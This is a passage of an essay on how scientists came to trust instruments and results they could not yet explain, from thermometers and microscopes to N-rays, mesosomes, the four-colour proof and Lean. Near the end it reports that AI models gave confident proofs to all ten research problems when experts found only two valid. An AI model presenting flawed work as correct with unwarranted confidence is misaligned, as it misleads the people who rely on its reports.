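A user can check a thermometer in melting ice and in steam, as NIST recommends, but only because earlier scientists learned how to make these temperatures reliable. When the Royal Society in London appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, the boiling points marked on even the best ones differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) retells the story from a book by the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang. Jean-André De Luc of Geneva spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled explosively. Steam at standard air pressure turned out to be a better fixed point than boiling water.

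Two fixed points still leave open what happens between them. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, compares thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water. All of them read 0 at the freezing point and 100 at the boiling point. But when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol thermometer reads 44 and the water thermometer 26. To find out which is right, one would have to know the true temperature, and only thermometers measure that. Chang sets out the circle in general terms:

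1. Scientists want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature, that they cannot observe directly.
2. They infer it from a quantity Y that they can observe, such as the height of a column of mercury.
3. For this they need a law that gives X as a function of Y, or X = f(Y).
4. They cannot test the law without values of both X and Y, and they have no values of X.

De Luc tested thermometer liquids by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he expected to be halfway between the two in temperature. His scale had 80 degrees, so he expected a reading of 40. Mercury gave 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, and he concluded that nature had given people mercury for making thermometers. However, he had assumed that it takes the same amount of heat to warm water by one degree at any temperature. The chemist John Dalton rejected this assumption and thought the mixtures were hotter than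 De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy, who followed Antoine Lavoisier's theory of heat, thought they were cooler. Nobody could settle the matter without a correct theory of heat, and the available theories contradicted one another.

Pierre-Simon Laplace argued for air instead. Like Dalton and Haüy, he believed that heat was due to a fluid called caloric. If ρ is the density of a gas, c the free caloric in each molecule, and K₁ and K₂ are constants, his theory gave

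pressure: P = K₁ρ²c²

temperature: T = K₂ρc²

Dividing the first equation by the second gives P = (K₁/K₂)ρT, so at constant pressure the volume of a gas grows in proportion to its temperature, which makes it suitable for a thermometer. This conclusion was nearly right, but physicists later abandoned caloric, so anyone who trusted air thermometers because of Laplace's explanation did so for a bad reason.

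The French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that required no theory of heat. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer shows the true temperature, all thermometers of that type must agree, because nothing can have two temperatures at once. He therefore made mercury thermometers from different kinds of glass and compared them. NYU reproduces the results he published in 1847. All the thermometers agreed at 100 °C, but above that they drifted apart. The table gives their readings in degrees Celsius when an air thermometer showed 150, 250 and 350:

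| Glass of the mercury thermometer | Air at 150 | Air at 250 | Air at 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal | 150.40 | 253.00 | 360.50 |
| Ordinary glass | 149.80 | 250.05 | 354.00 |
| Green glass | 150.30 | 251.85 | – |
| Swedish glass | 150.15 | 251.44 | – |

Two mercury thermometers that both read correctly in ice and steam differed by 6.5 degrees at 350 °C. Regnault then compared two air thermometers containing air at different densities, and they never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to about 340 °C. He concluded that only the air thermometer could be trusted above 100 °C.

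He had ruled out mercury as a standard for high temperatures but, as NYU also notes, he had not established that air expands evenly with temperature. If two types of thermometer had each passed his test but disagreed, he could not have chosen between them. He also used mercury thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in the thin tubes of his apparatus. This did little harm, because the tubes held very little air and mercury was nearly as good as air at low temperatures.

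William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, provided the explanation. In 1854 he defined the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. This definition does not depend on mercury, air or any other substance. Nobody can build such an engine, so Thomson and James Joule measured how real gases change temperature as they expand, and used the results to estimate how far a gas thermometer departs from an ideal one. They still had to use thermometers to make these measurements. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, they established that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with the new scale for practical purposes. The theory therefore confirmed the choice Regnault had made without it, and allowed physicists to correct the small errors that remained.

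Chang calls this way of working epistemic iteration. Scientists start from a standard they cannot fully justify, then later use the results it gives to correct it. Several weak standards can also support one another. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which turns a temperature difference into a voltage. None was certain to work in such cold, but all gave about −40 °C.

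### The microscope

For a long time it was reasonable to distrust the microscope. Simple lenses focus red and blue light at different points, and light from the edge of the lens at a different point from light near the middle, so early microscopes gave blurred images with coloured smears. Xavier Bichat, often regarded as the founder of the study of tissues, would not allow one in his laboratory in 1800. He objected that when people observe in obscurity, each sees in his own way. Hacking considers the ban perfectly sensible. As late as the 1860s, microscopists were arguing about whether certain globules were part of living matter, and the globules turned out to be artefacts of the instrument.

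Users also wrongly assumed that a microscope worked by ordinary refraction, like a strong magnifying glass. In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe showed that the image of very fine detail depends on diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through narrow gaps. To show two close lines as separate, the lens has to collect some of the light that they bend aside as well as the light that goes straight through. This explained why microscopes can show only a limited amount of detail. It also suggested that filling the space between specimen and lens with oil would reveal more, because the lens would catch more of the bent light.

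But many of the advances did not depend on Abbe. New dyes made transparent cells visible, and as late as 1910 the best English microscopes, whose makers relied mainly on experience, were at least as good as those from Abbe's firm, Zeiss. People had rightly believed much of what they saw before 1873. Hacking gives a later example in which scientists continued to trust an instrument's pictures after the theory of the instrument changed completely. They first thought that the field emission microscope showed something like the shadows of molecules, and later decided that its pictures came from diffraction.

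Hacking argues that trust in microscopes comes from practice. A biologist can push a fine glass needle into a cell, turn a screw and watch fluid come out of the tip. She knows what she did, so she can tell whether the image changes as it should. She doesn't need to know much optics for this, although the microscope's designer does.

Hacking's main argument concerns dots that an electron microscope shows in blood platelets. The dots could have been artefacts, and Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were. The researchers mounted slices of platelets on a metal grid with a letter in each square, photographed them with the electron microscope, and then viewed the same squares with a fluorescence microscope, which detects light given off by a dyed specimen. The dots were in the same places. Five minutes after examining the pictures, Skaer knew he had been wrong. An electron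 beam and a glowing dye have almost nothing in common physically, and Hacking thinks it would be a preposterous coincidence if both repeatedly produced the same false pattern.

The grid provides a second argument. Its makers draw it in ink at a readable size, shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. The same letters appear in the same squares under any of a dozen kinds of microscope. Someone who doubted the image would have to believe that the shrinking had destroyed the pattern and that each microscope independently produced an image of it by chance.

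Hacking admits that neither argument is conclusive, and that biologists also rely on chemistry to identify what they see. The grid shows that microscopes represent metal letters correctly, but this doesn't establish that they represent a living cell correctly. Comparing two microscopes also can't expose every artefact. If slicing or drying a cell creates a new structure, both microscopes will show it because it is really in the specimen.

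### Who has to judge the known cases

Users of these instruments had no theory of how they worked, so they tested them on cases they already knew, asked other people to repeat the observations, and compared instruments that were unlikely to share a fault. Repetition on its own is the weakest of these checks, because any number of people can see the same globules through similar lenses. Comparing instruments is a stronger check, but users need some understanding of the instruments to know that they are independent. Hacking can call electron beams and fluorescence unrelated only because physicists know a good deal about both. Two neural networks might agree because they learned the same mistake from the same data, and a user who knew nothing about their training could not tell.

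Testing an instrument on known cases seems to require a person who can recognise them. The Venetians on the bell tower had seen churches before, and anyone who can read can check the letters on the grid. But an untrained observer may be little help. Magini's guests had good eyes but missed the moons, and Hacking says that a philosopher cannot tell a speck of dust from a fruit fly's salivary gland until he has dissected a fly under the microscope.

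*Experience Generalized* (2025) criticises Hacking for taking human sight as the standard. It argues that sight is prone to illusions, and that an instrument should be judged by whether a physical process connects it to the thing studied in a way that lets people infer the thing's properties. In the test for arsenic that James Marsh published in 1836, a chemist had to look at the colour of a flame and the deposit it left on cold glass, and could also check for a smell like garlic. Automatic analysers have since replaced almost all tests of this kind. In ptychography, a form of microscopy, the instrument records a series of blurred patterns that look nothing like the specimen, and a computer calculates the image from them.

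Regnault's experiments support this criticism. No human skin could have felt the difference between his two air thermometers, and he didn't need to know the true temperature of anything above 100 °C. A machine could have compared the readings. But Regnault decided what to vary, and that a difference of 0.3 degrees was close enough while 6.5 was not. These decisions belong to what the first section called subordination of judgement. Whoever makes them has to know what a serious disagreement would look like, which takes much less than explaining the instrument.

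People can test an instrument they can't explain well only where they have something to compare its results with. In the summer of 1610 Galileo turned his telescope to Saturn and saw a large body with a smaller one on each side. In 1612 the two smaller ones vanished. He treated them as moons and predicted very accurately when they would return. They were the two ends of Saturn's ring, which is nearly invisible when it is edge-on to the Earth. His telescope had passed its tests on churches, stars and the moons of Jupiter, but nobody had ever seen a planet with a ring, so he had no known case to compare Saturn with.

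## Unexplained results that lasted and unexplained results that were errors

Galileo correctly saw that something stuck out on either side of Saturn, but he mistook it for a pair of moons. When an instrument shows something nobody can explain, scientists have to decide how far to believe it before they know whether it is right. Some of these results have lasted, including the dark lines in the Sun's spectrum, X-rays, and the magnetic stripes on the floor of the Pacific. Others were errors. Many physicists reported seeing N-rays, a radiation that does not exist, and for more than twenty years biologists photographed mesosomes, structures inside bacteria that were produced by the chemicals used to prepare the samples.

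### Dark lines in sunlight

A prism spreads sunlight into a band of colours, the solar spectrum. The English chemist William Hyde Wollaston noticed a few dark gaps in it in 1802. Joseph von Fraunhofer, a Bavarian optician with much better glass, found them independently in 1814, mapped more than 570 and labelled the most prominent with letters. He could not explain the lines, but he could show that they did not come from his apparatus. A flaw in the prism would have produced the same lines whatever the source of the light. Light from Venus, which reflects sunlight, had the same lines as the solar spectrum, but light from the star Sirius had different ones.

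Fraunhofer also used the lines to measure glass. A lens maker has to know how strongly a piece of glass bends each colour, but yellow shades into orange without a clear edge, so two people who measure "yellow" may measure different things. Each dark line is sharp and always appears at the same colour, so Fraunhofer measured how strongly his glass bent light at the lines. He used these measurements to design telescope lenses that brought the colours to nearly the same focus.

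The first part of the explanation took 45 years. A flame containing table salt gives off yellow light at exactly the position of Fraunhofer's dark D line in the spectrum. In 1859 the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff, in Heidelberg, let sunlight pass through such a flame, expecting the yellow light to fill in the dark line. With strong sunlight the line became darker instead. He concluded that sodium vapour absorbs the same colour that it emits, and that the Sun's atmosphere contains sodium. He and the chemist Robert Bunsen established that each element has its own pattern of lines, which gave chemists a new method of analysis. By 1861 they had discovered caesium and rubidium from lines that matched no known element.

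Neither man could say why sodium's lines are yellow and not green. In 1885 Johann Jakob Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the wavelengths of hydrogen's four visible lines:

λ = 364.56 nm × n² / (n² − 4), with n = 3, 4, 5 or 6

For n = 3 this gives

λ = 364.56 nm × 9 / 5 = 656.21 nm

which is hydrogen's red line. The Swedish physicist Anders Ångström had measured it at 656.21 nm. Balmer had chosen the formula to fit the four lines, so its agreement with them is weak evidence. A better test came from n = 7, which gives 396.97 nm. Balmer knew of no such line until a colleague told him that astronomers had already measured more hydrogen lines, in the violet and ultraviolet, and his formula fitted those as well. He still had no physical reason for it.

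Niels Bohr supplied one in 1913. He proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies, equal to −13.6/n² electronvolts (a small unit of energy). When it drops from level n to level 2, the atom gives off the difference as light. For n = 3:

energy = 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9) = 1.89 electronvolts

wavelength = 1240 / 1.89 = 656 nm

The number 1240 converts electronvolts into nanometres. Bohr calculated the 13.6 from the electron's mass and charge and Planck's constant, so he didn't have to fit it to the lines. His theory also corrected an error by astronomers, who had attributed a series of lines in the light of the star Zeta Puppis to hydrogen. Bohr said they came from helium that had lost an electron, and a physicist in Manchester then produced them in a tube of helium that showed no hydrogen lines.

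Astronomers also misidentified the source of other unexplained lines, although the lines themselves were reliable. In 1864 William Huggins saw green lines in a nebula that matched no known element, and astronomers proposed a new one, nebulium. In 1927 Ira Bowen showed that the lines came from oxygen atoms that had lost two electrons. Astronomers proposed another element, "coronium", to explain a green line from the Sun's outer atmosphere. Walter Grotrian and Bengt Edlén traced that line to iron atoms that had lost about half of their 26 electrons. The astronomers had reasoned just as Bunsen and Kirchhoff did with caesium, but chemists could separate caesium compounds from mineral water and weigh them, and nobody could do that with a nebula.

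### X-rays

In November 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen, a physicist in Würzburg, was passing electricity through a glass tube that contained very little gas. He had covered the tube with black cardboard, yet a nearby fluorescent screen glowed. He spent about seven weeks testing the effect before he published it. The screen lit up even behind a book of a thousand pages, while a thin sheet of lead blocked nearly all the rays. When he used a magnet to move the spot where the current struck the glass, the source of the rays moved with it. The rays also blackened photographic plates. He called them X-rays because he did not know what they were, and he wrongly guessed that they were a lengthwise vibration of the ether.

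Many laboratories already owned suitable tubes, and within weeks doctors were using X-rays to look at broken bones and find needles and bullets. They could check the pictures without any theory of the rays, because a surgeon could cut where the photograph showed a needle and see whether it was there.

The doctors knew much less about what the rays did to the body. Early in 1896, John Daniel of Vanderbilt University in Tennessee wanted to look for a bullet in a child's head and first tried an hour's exposure on a colleague, William Dudley. Three weeks later Dudley had a bald patch where the tube had been. Other users reported burns, which some people blamed on electric discharges or ultraviolet light. To find the cause, the American engineer Elihu Thomson exposed one of his own fingers, which swelled and blistered. In 1901 the Boston dentist William Rollins showed that X-rays could kill guinea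 pigs even when he shielded them from electrical effects. These warnings came too late for Clarence Dally, an assistant of Thomas Edison, who died in 1904 after surgeons had amputated both his arms. They also came too late for John Hall-Edwards, who had pioneered medical X-rays in Birmingham and lost his left arm in 1908.

Physicists began to settle the nature of X-rays in spring 1912. Max von Laue suggested that if X-rays were waves much shorter than those of light, the regular rows of atoms in a crystal should scatter them in a few definite directions. Walter Friedrich and Paul Knipping sent an X-ray beam through a crystal and recorded a pattern of spots on a photographic plate. The pattern confirmed that X-rays behave as very short waves, and it gave scientists a way to work out how atoms are arranged in crystals.

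If medicine had waited for this explanation, patients would have gone without X-ray pictures for about sixteen years, and doctors would still not have known about the burns, because a pattern of spots from a crystal doesn't show what X-rays do to skin. Shoe shops X-rayed their customers' feet from the 1920s into the 1950s, long after physicists knew what X-rays were. The missing knowledge was about doses and living tissue. Thomson and Rollins obtained it by experiment, and it would have protected people better than an understanding of the rays themselves. Anyone who would forbid the practical use of a result until people understand it therefore has to specify what people must understand about it.

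### Magnetic stripes on the Pacific floor

In 1955 the British geophysicist Ronald Mason got permission to tow a magnetometer behind a US survey ship that was sailing back and forth along parallel lines off the west coast of North America. Mason and Arthur Raff subtracted the Earth's smooth main magnetic field from the readings, and in 1961 they published maps of what remained. The maps showed long stripes running roughly north to south, each typically tens of kilometres wide, where the field was alternately slightly stronger and slightly weaker than expected. Geologists knew of no similar pattern on land.

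They found a use for the stripes anyway. The pattern broke off at long fractures in the sea floor and continued on the other side, but shifted. Victor Vacquier and his colleagues slid the two halves of the map past each other until the stripes matched. At one fracture the shift was more than 1,000 kilometres, which they took as the distance the two sides had slipped. They had measured the shift correctly but misinterpreted it. In 1965 the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson explained how sea floor can form in offset sections, so that the stripes on either side never lined up.

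In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explained the stripes by combining two ideas that many geologists still doubted. Harry Hess had proposed that new sea floor forms at underwater ridges and moves away on both sides. Other researchers had evidence from old lavas that the Earth's magnetic field occasionally reverses, so that north becomes south. As molten rock cools at a ridge, it becomes magnetised in the direction of the field at that time. Rock that formed when the field pointed as it does today slightly strengthens the present field, and rock from a reversed period weakens it. Lawrence Morley in Canada had reached the same idea independently, but two journals rejected his paper.

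The hypothesis allowed geologists to calculate how fast the sea floor moves. The last reversal was about 780,000 years ago. If the first boundary between stripes lies 35 kilometres from the ridge, then

speed = 35 km / 780,000 years ≈ 4.5 cm a year

on that side. It also implied that the stripes on one side of a ridge should mirror those on the other. Vine and Matthews had little evidence of this in 1963, and many colleagues were unconvinced. In 1966 Walter Pitman examined a magnetic record from a ship that had crossed a ridge in the South Pacific, and its two halves were nearly mirror images.

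More measurements of the same kind would only have produced more stripes. The explanation let geologists work out where to look next and what they should find there if it was right, and it turned an odd pattern into some of the best evidence that continents move.

### N-rays

In early 1903, René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, was studying X-rays with a tiny electric spark that seemed to him to brighten when the rays fell on it. When he placed a quartz prism in the beam, the spark seemed to brighten when it was off to one side, as if the prism had bent the rays. Since X-rays passed through prisms without bending, he concluded that he had found a new kind of light, which he later named N-rays, after his city. He had imagined the brightening, though his reasoning from it was sound.

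The reports Blondlot collected in *"N" Rays* (1905) look like careful work. He checked that the effect disappeared when he turned the prism the wrong way or replaced it with a flat plate. He calculated how strongly quartz bends the rays from a gas lamp and got 2.93 with one lens and 2.942 with another. He found that dry cigarette paper let the rays through and wet paper stopped them. He also found explanations for conflicting results. He decided that rock salt had seemed to block the rays only because his piece was unpolished, and his colleague Bichat traced the opacity of lead to a layer of oxide and carbonate on its surface. But he always knew how he had arranged the apparatus when he judged the spark.

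According to *September 1904*, a short history from the American Physical Society, physicists soon reported that the Sun gave off N-rays and that a brick could store them. Augustin Charpentier said that rabbits, frogs and the human brain emitted them, and predicted that doctors would use them to see the outlines of organs. The Spectator's *Science and Accuracy* (1907) counts 176 original papers between 1903 and 1906, and mentions the claim that chloroform could stop a steel bar from giving off the rays.

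Many skilled physicists, however, saw nothing. Believers answered that these physicists' eyes were not sensitive enough. Blondlot told observers to see the light without looking straight at it, as an Impressionist painter sees a landscape, and added, "Some people, in fact, never succeed." Anyone who accepted this could explain away every failure to see the rays.

The American physicist Robert Wood, who had failed in his own laboratory, visited Nancy in the summer of 1904. Hines, in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, reprints the letter Wood afterwards sent to the journal Nature. Wood saw no changes in brightness himself, so he tested whether the others did:

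- He moved his hand in and out of the rays and asked them to say when. They never got it right, and they reported changes while his hand was still.
- An aluminium prism supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum with bright and dark places. Wood removed it in the dark, and the experimenter went on finding them where they had been.
- He asked them to judge from the screen which way round the prism stood. They were wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue.
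- A steel file near the eyes supposedly made a dim clock face clearer. Wood secretly replaced it with a piece of wood, and the clock face still seemed clearer.

The three trials with the prism prove little alone, since someone guessing would get all three wrong about one time in eight. Removing the prism is much stronger evidence, because no spectrum should have remained without it. Wood had also noticed that the reported bright and dark places lay less than a tenth of a millimetre apart in a beam about three millimetres wide. He knew enough optics to find this surprising, but his hosts told him it was one of the astonishing properties of the rays.

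Blondlot had photographs in which the spark looked brighter with the rays than without them. Wood objected that the spark's brightness constantly varied by about a quarter. He also objected that somebody moved the plate by hand every five seconds to expose the two images in turn, and a person who knew which image was which could unconsciously expose one slightly longer. Wood proposed a test with two sealed, identical-looking screens, one containing wet paper and the other dry paper. One person would choose the screen and record the choice, and another would take the photographs without knowing which screen was in use.

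The French journal Revue Scientifique suggested a similar test, using sealed boxes that held either lead or tempered steel. The Spectator reports that Blondlot refused because the phenomena were "far too delicate" for it. According to the APS, almost nobody believed in N-rays within months of Wood's letter, although Blondlot continued to work on them for years. He was almost certainly honest. The Spectator tells of a lecturer demonstrating the telephone who repeatedly heard a trumpet at the other end of the line, although his audience could not hear it and the trumpeter, who had mistaken the day, was not there.

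### Mesosomes

Photographs taken under better conditions can also mislead. In 1953 George Chapman and James Hillier, using an electron microscope, saw folded bags of membrane inside bacteria. Biologists later named them mesosomes and suggested that they helped the cell divide, build its wall or copy its DNA. The bags were in the specimens, and anyone could see them in the pictures.

A living cell contains water and would not survive in the vacuum of an ordinary electron microscope. Biologists therefore fixed the cell, preserving its structure with chemicals such as osmium tetroxide, then removed the water and cut the cell into thin slices. In about 1967 Nanne Nanninga, in Amsterdam, began to use freeze-fracture instead. In this method, the researcher freezes the cell, breaks it open, coats the broken surface with a thin film and examines the film. In *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*,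 Nanninga recalls that he found no mesosomes in cells he had only frozen, but that they appeared when he treated cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing them. The chemical was probably the cause, because he had changed only that step.

Nanninga remembers that this met with disbelief and sometimes open hostility at conferences, and he softened the last sentence of his 1971 paper to advise only "some care" with chemically fixed material. Part of the resistance may have come from theory. According to *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a memoir by another member of the Amsterdam laboratory, François Jacob, Sydney Brenner and François Cuzin had proposed that a bacterium's DNA is connected to the plasma membrane, the thin layer that encloses the cell's contents, and that this connection would help the cell divide the DNA between two daughters. Microscopists often saw mesosomes touching the DNA, and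 the laboratory's director took such contacts as confirmation of the model. *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (Hudson, 2003) dates the retraction of the discovery to the late 1970s and early 1980s.

The case became a test of the argument from agreement between techniques, which Hacking used for the dots in blood platelets. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen pointed out in 1993 that for 15 years microscopists had treated images of specimens prepared in various ways as evidence for mesosomes. If agreement could distinguish real structures from artefacts, he argued, it should have exposed mesosomes as artefacts. *Defending Robustness*, a reply published online in 2022, defends agreement as a criterion. Rasmussen's example still shows that counting techniques is not enough, because much of the early evidence for mesosomes shared one step, chemical fixation.

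Biologists have learned to check for this. *The Stack*, which describes a new structure in an Antarctic bacterium, names mesosomes among the most common artefacts reported from the older methods. But structures dismissed as artefacts can still reflect real differences between cells. For *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont*, researchers treated bacteria with a toxin that an insect's microbes make. They often found mesosome-like structures in the treated cells, but these were inconspicuous in untreated cells. Fixation alone can't explain the difference, and the researchers took it as a sign of membrane damage.

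Some similar folds may exist in healthy bacteria. In January 2026 *Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans* described elaborate folds of the inner membrane in bacteria frozen in their natural, watery state. This does not support the old claim that mesosomes are a normal part of bacteria in general, because the structures Nanninga studied appeared only with fixation, whereas these appeared without it.

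### What separated the two groups

The table compares the five results. The last column shows what people did before they had an explanation or a refutation.

| Result | First report | Explanation or refutation | Years between | Done meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark lines in sunlight | 1814 (Fraunhofer) | Explained: absorption, 1859; wavelengths in hydrogen, 1913 | 45 and 99 | Measured glass; analysed chemicals and found new elements from 1859 |
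| X-rays | 1895 | Explained: very short waves, from 1912 | about 16 | Diagnosed patients; injured patients and operators |
| Magnetic stripes | 1961 (maps from a survey begun in 1955) | Explained: 1963; strong confirmation, 1966 | 2 | Matched the sea floor across fractures |
| N-rays | 1903 | Refuted: 1904 | about 1½ | Reported new properties; proposed medical imaging |
| Mesosomes | 1953 | Refuted: 1970s | about 25 | Proposed functions in the cell |

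The initial explanations for the five results did not show which would last. Röntgen called his rays X-rays because he did not know what they were. Blondlot thought N-rays were a variety of light, and he reported their wavelengths. Mesosomes had several proposed functions and fitted a leading model of how bacteria divide their DNA. An editor who required an explanation before accepting a new kind of radiation would have had more reason to accept N-rays in 1904 than X-rays when Röntgen first reported them.

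An editor has to judge the explanation for a result before he knows whether the result is real, and a false result can come with an explanation that looks perfectly good. A defender of the comprehension requirement can rightly reply that nobody understood N-rays, because there was nothing to understand, but that does not help the editor make this judgment.

The number of confirmations was no better guide, since scores of papers had reported N-rays and years of photographs had shown mesosomes. Both errors came to light when someone removed the supposed cause, or changed one step in the procedure, and checked whether the result was what it should have been if the phenomenon were real. The N-ray spectrum was still reported after the prism that should have been producing it was removed, and mesosomes disappeared when cells were prepared without fixation. Fraunhofer had made a similar check before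 publishing by looking at a different star, and Röntgen had done so by moving the source of the rays.

Such tests take some understanding. Wood had to know what a prism does to light, and Nanninga had to know which step in the preparation might create a fold, though neither needed a theory of the thing he was testing. The test also has to be feasible, which may be why the belief in mesosomes lasted so much longer than the belief in N-rays. Wood only had to remove the prism in the dark. To show that mesosomes came from fixation, biologists needed a good way to look inside a bacterium without fixing it, and for years they had none.

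Scientists therefore decided which results to believe mostly by testing them. Explanations mattered more for deciding what the results meant. Bohr's theory reassigned spectral lines from hydrogen to helium, Bowen's showed that a supposed element in nebulae did not exist, and Wilson's showed that an apparent slip of 1,000 kilometres was an offset that had been there from the beginning. In each case scientists had drawn a wrong conclusion from a sound measurement, and repeating the measurement would not have corrected it.

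### Why these cases give no success rate

Three of the five results were true, but this does not show that 60 per cent of all unexplained results are true. People remember the successes that later science depends on and forget most errors. N-rays are an exception because teachers use them as a warning.

Suppose that scientists announce 100 unexplained results, of which 10 are true and 90 are errors. A century later, historians still write about 9 of the true results and 3 of the errors. Anyone who learns about the subject from history books will find that 9 out of 12 results, or 75 per cent, were true, although only 10 per cent of the original 100 were.

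The bias can also run the other way, since historians may never hear of a real effect that a scientist saw but gave up on because no one could explain it. Morley's idea about the stripes nearly disappeared this way, and it survived partly because Vine and Matthews published the same idea. Collections of errors are no more representative. In 1953 the chemist Irving Langmuir gave a talk on what he called pathological science, "the science of things that aren't so", and included N-rays among his examples. He picked his cases because they had failed, so they can't show how often such claims fail.

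Rasmussen went further and, as Hudson reports, used the mesosome to attack philosophers who base general claims about science on its history. A few cases can still refute a universal claim. The solar lines refute the claim that scientists can never safely use what they can't explain, and N-rays refute the claim that a result is safe once many experts have confirmed it. To estimate a success rate, a historian could instead list every new radiation that physicists reported between 1895 and 1905, including forgotten ones, and count how many turned out to exist.

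## Machine proofs that mathematicians can check but not follow

Experimenters can test a result they don't understand by changing one part of the apparatus and looking again. For a long time mathematicians couldn't do anything similar, because the only way to check a proof was to follow it. Since the 1970s computers have taken over some of the checking. In 2026 AI systems began to prove famous conjectures with proofs that pass computer checks but that specialists struggle to read.

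### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a point may have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976, 124 years after Francis Guthrie raised the question.

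They supposed the theorem was false and considered a counterexample with as few countries as possible, so four colours would be enough for every smaller map. Such a map cannot contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, one could shrink that country to a point, colour the smaller map, and put the country back in a colour its neighbours don't use.

Countries with more neighbours are harder to deal with. Take a map in which exactly three countries meet at every corner and each country has at least three neighbours, and count the surrounding sea as a country. If c₃ is the number of countries with three neighbours, c₄ the number with four, and so on, then

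3c₃ + 2c₄ + c₅ = 12 + c₇ + 2c₈ + 3c₉ + …

The right-hand side is at least 12, so some country must have three, four or five neighbours. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published arguments meant to rule out all three cases. Mathematicians accepted his proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in the argument for five neighbours.

Appel and Haken replaced the country with five neighbours by a long list of larger groups of countries. They had to show that every map contains a group on the list, and that no group on the list can occur in a smallest counterexample. Together these mean there is no counterexample. The list had nearly 2,000 groups, which they later cut to 1,482. They did the first part largely by hand, on hundreds of pages. For the second part, a computer went through the possible colourings around each group, which took more than a thousand hours.

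In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken's argument for the four-colour theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. A mathematician can survey a traditional proof, which means reading it from beginning to end and checking every step. Nobody can survey the computer's part of Appel and Haken's argument, so anyone who accepts the theorem relies partly on evidence that the machine works, much as a physicist relies on an experiment. Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, whose colleagues trusted him so much that "Simon says" became an acceptable step in a proof. Tymoczko accepted the theorem because people had better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians had for trusting Simon, but he concluded that mathematicians had changed what they meant by a proof.

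Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that long hand calculations also depend on the belief that the person made no slips. Paul Teller argued that surveying is only a way to find out whether something is a proof, and that there may be other ways. Later history supports them, since the part done by hand caused at least as much trouble as the part done by computer. Neil Robertson and three colleagues gave up trying to read the original proof and in the 1990s produced a simpler one with 633 groups, again using a computer. According to Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, confidence in the theorem grew gradually and became almost universal after this second proof. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished translating the whole argument into a language that let another program check every step.

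The theorem is therefore verified, but nobody has found a short explanation of why four colours are enough. William Thurston, a leading geometer, wrote in a 1994 essay that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth. People also wanted to understand a proof, and Thurston thought the purpose of mathematicians was to advance human understanding. He cited his own early work on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He had proved theorems so quickly that other mathematicians began to leave the subject. He attributed this to having shared too little of the thinking behind his theorems, rather than to the subject being exhausted.

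### What a proof assistant certifies

Gonthier's program was a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The best known today is Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended. Suppose a user wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. She first defines an even number as 2 times some whole number. If m = 2a and n = 2b, then

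m + n = 2a + 2b = 2(a + b)

She has to give Lean a justification for each equality, in this case the definition and a rule of arithmetic. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and from theorems it has already checked. Many of these theorems are in Mathlib, a shared library. The kernel checks a proof with millions of steps in the same way.

The kernel cannot check whether a definition means what the user intended. If she had typed 4 instead of 2, it would still have accepted the proof, but the theorem would be about multiples of 4. Some mismatches are harder to notice. Mathlib sets 1/0 equal to 0 for convenience, so a user can prove in Lean that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0, which is false in ordinary mathematics. Someone therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, and compare them with the original conjecture.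 This usually takes far less time than reading the proof.

Lean has also had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Hacking recommended the same kind of comparison between independent instruments for microscopes.

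Until recently the main obstacle was the labour. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, translating a single page of a textbook proof could take days or weeks, even when the library already contained all the concepts it used. Mathematicians sometimes thought the effort worthwhile. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner, asked Lean users to check a proof of his because nobody else knew the area well enough to be sure of it. They confirmed the proof after half a year.

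AI has made formalisation much faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in early September 2026 a swarm of Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in about 13 million lines of code. By November the company said it could do the same in 30 hours. Experts accepted the Fermat formalisation, although a few months earlier they had found many errors in Meta's formalisation of 26 textbooks.

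This kind of checking matters more for AI proofs than for human ones. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, told Live Science that bad mathematicians used to be bad writers too, so a reader could often tell from the style that something was wrong. AI systems write convincingly whether or not they are right. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians gave them ten unpublished research problems in a test called First Proof. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, models such as GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink gave a confident proof for every problem, but experts found that only two worked.

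### From a readable counterexample to Navier-Stokes

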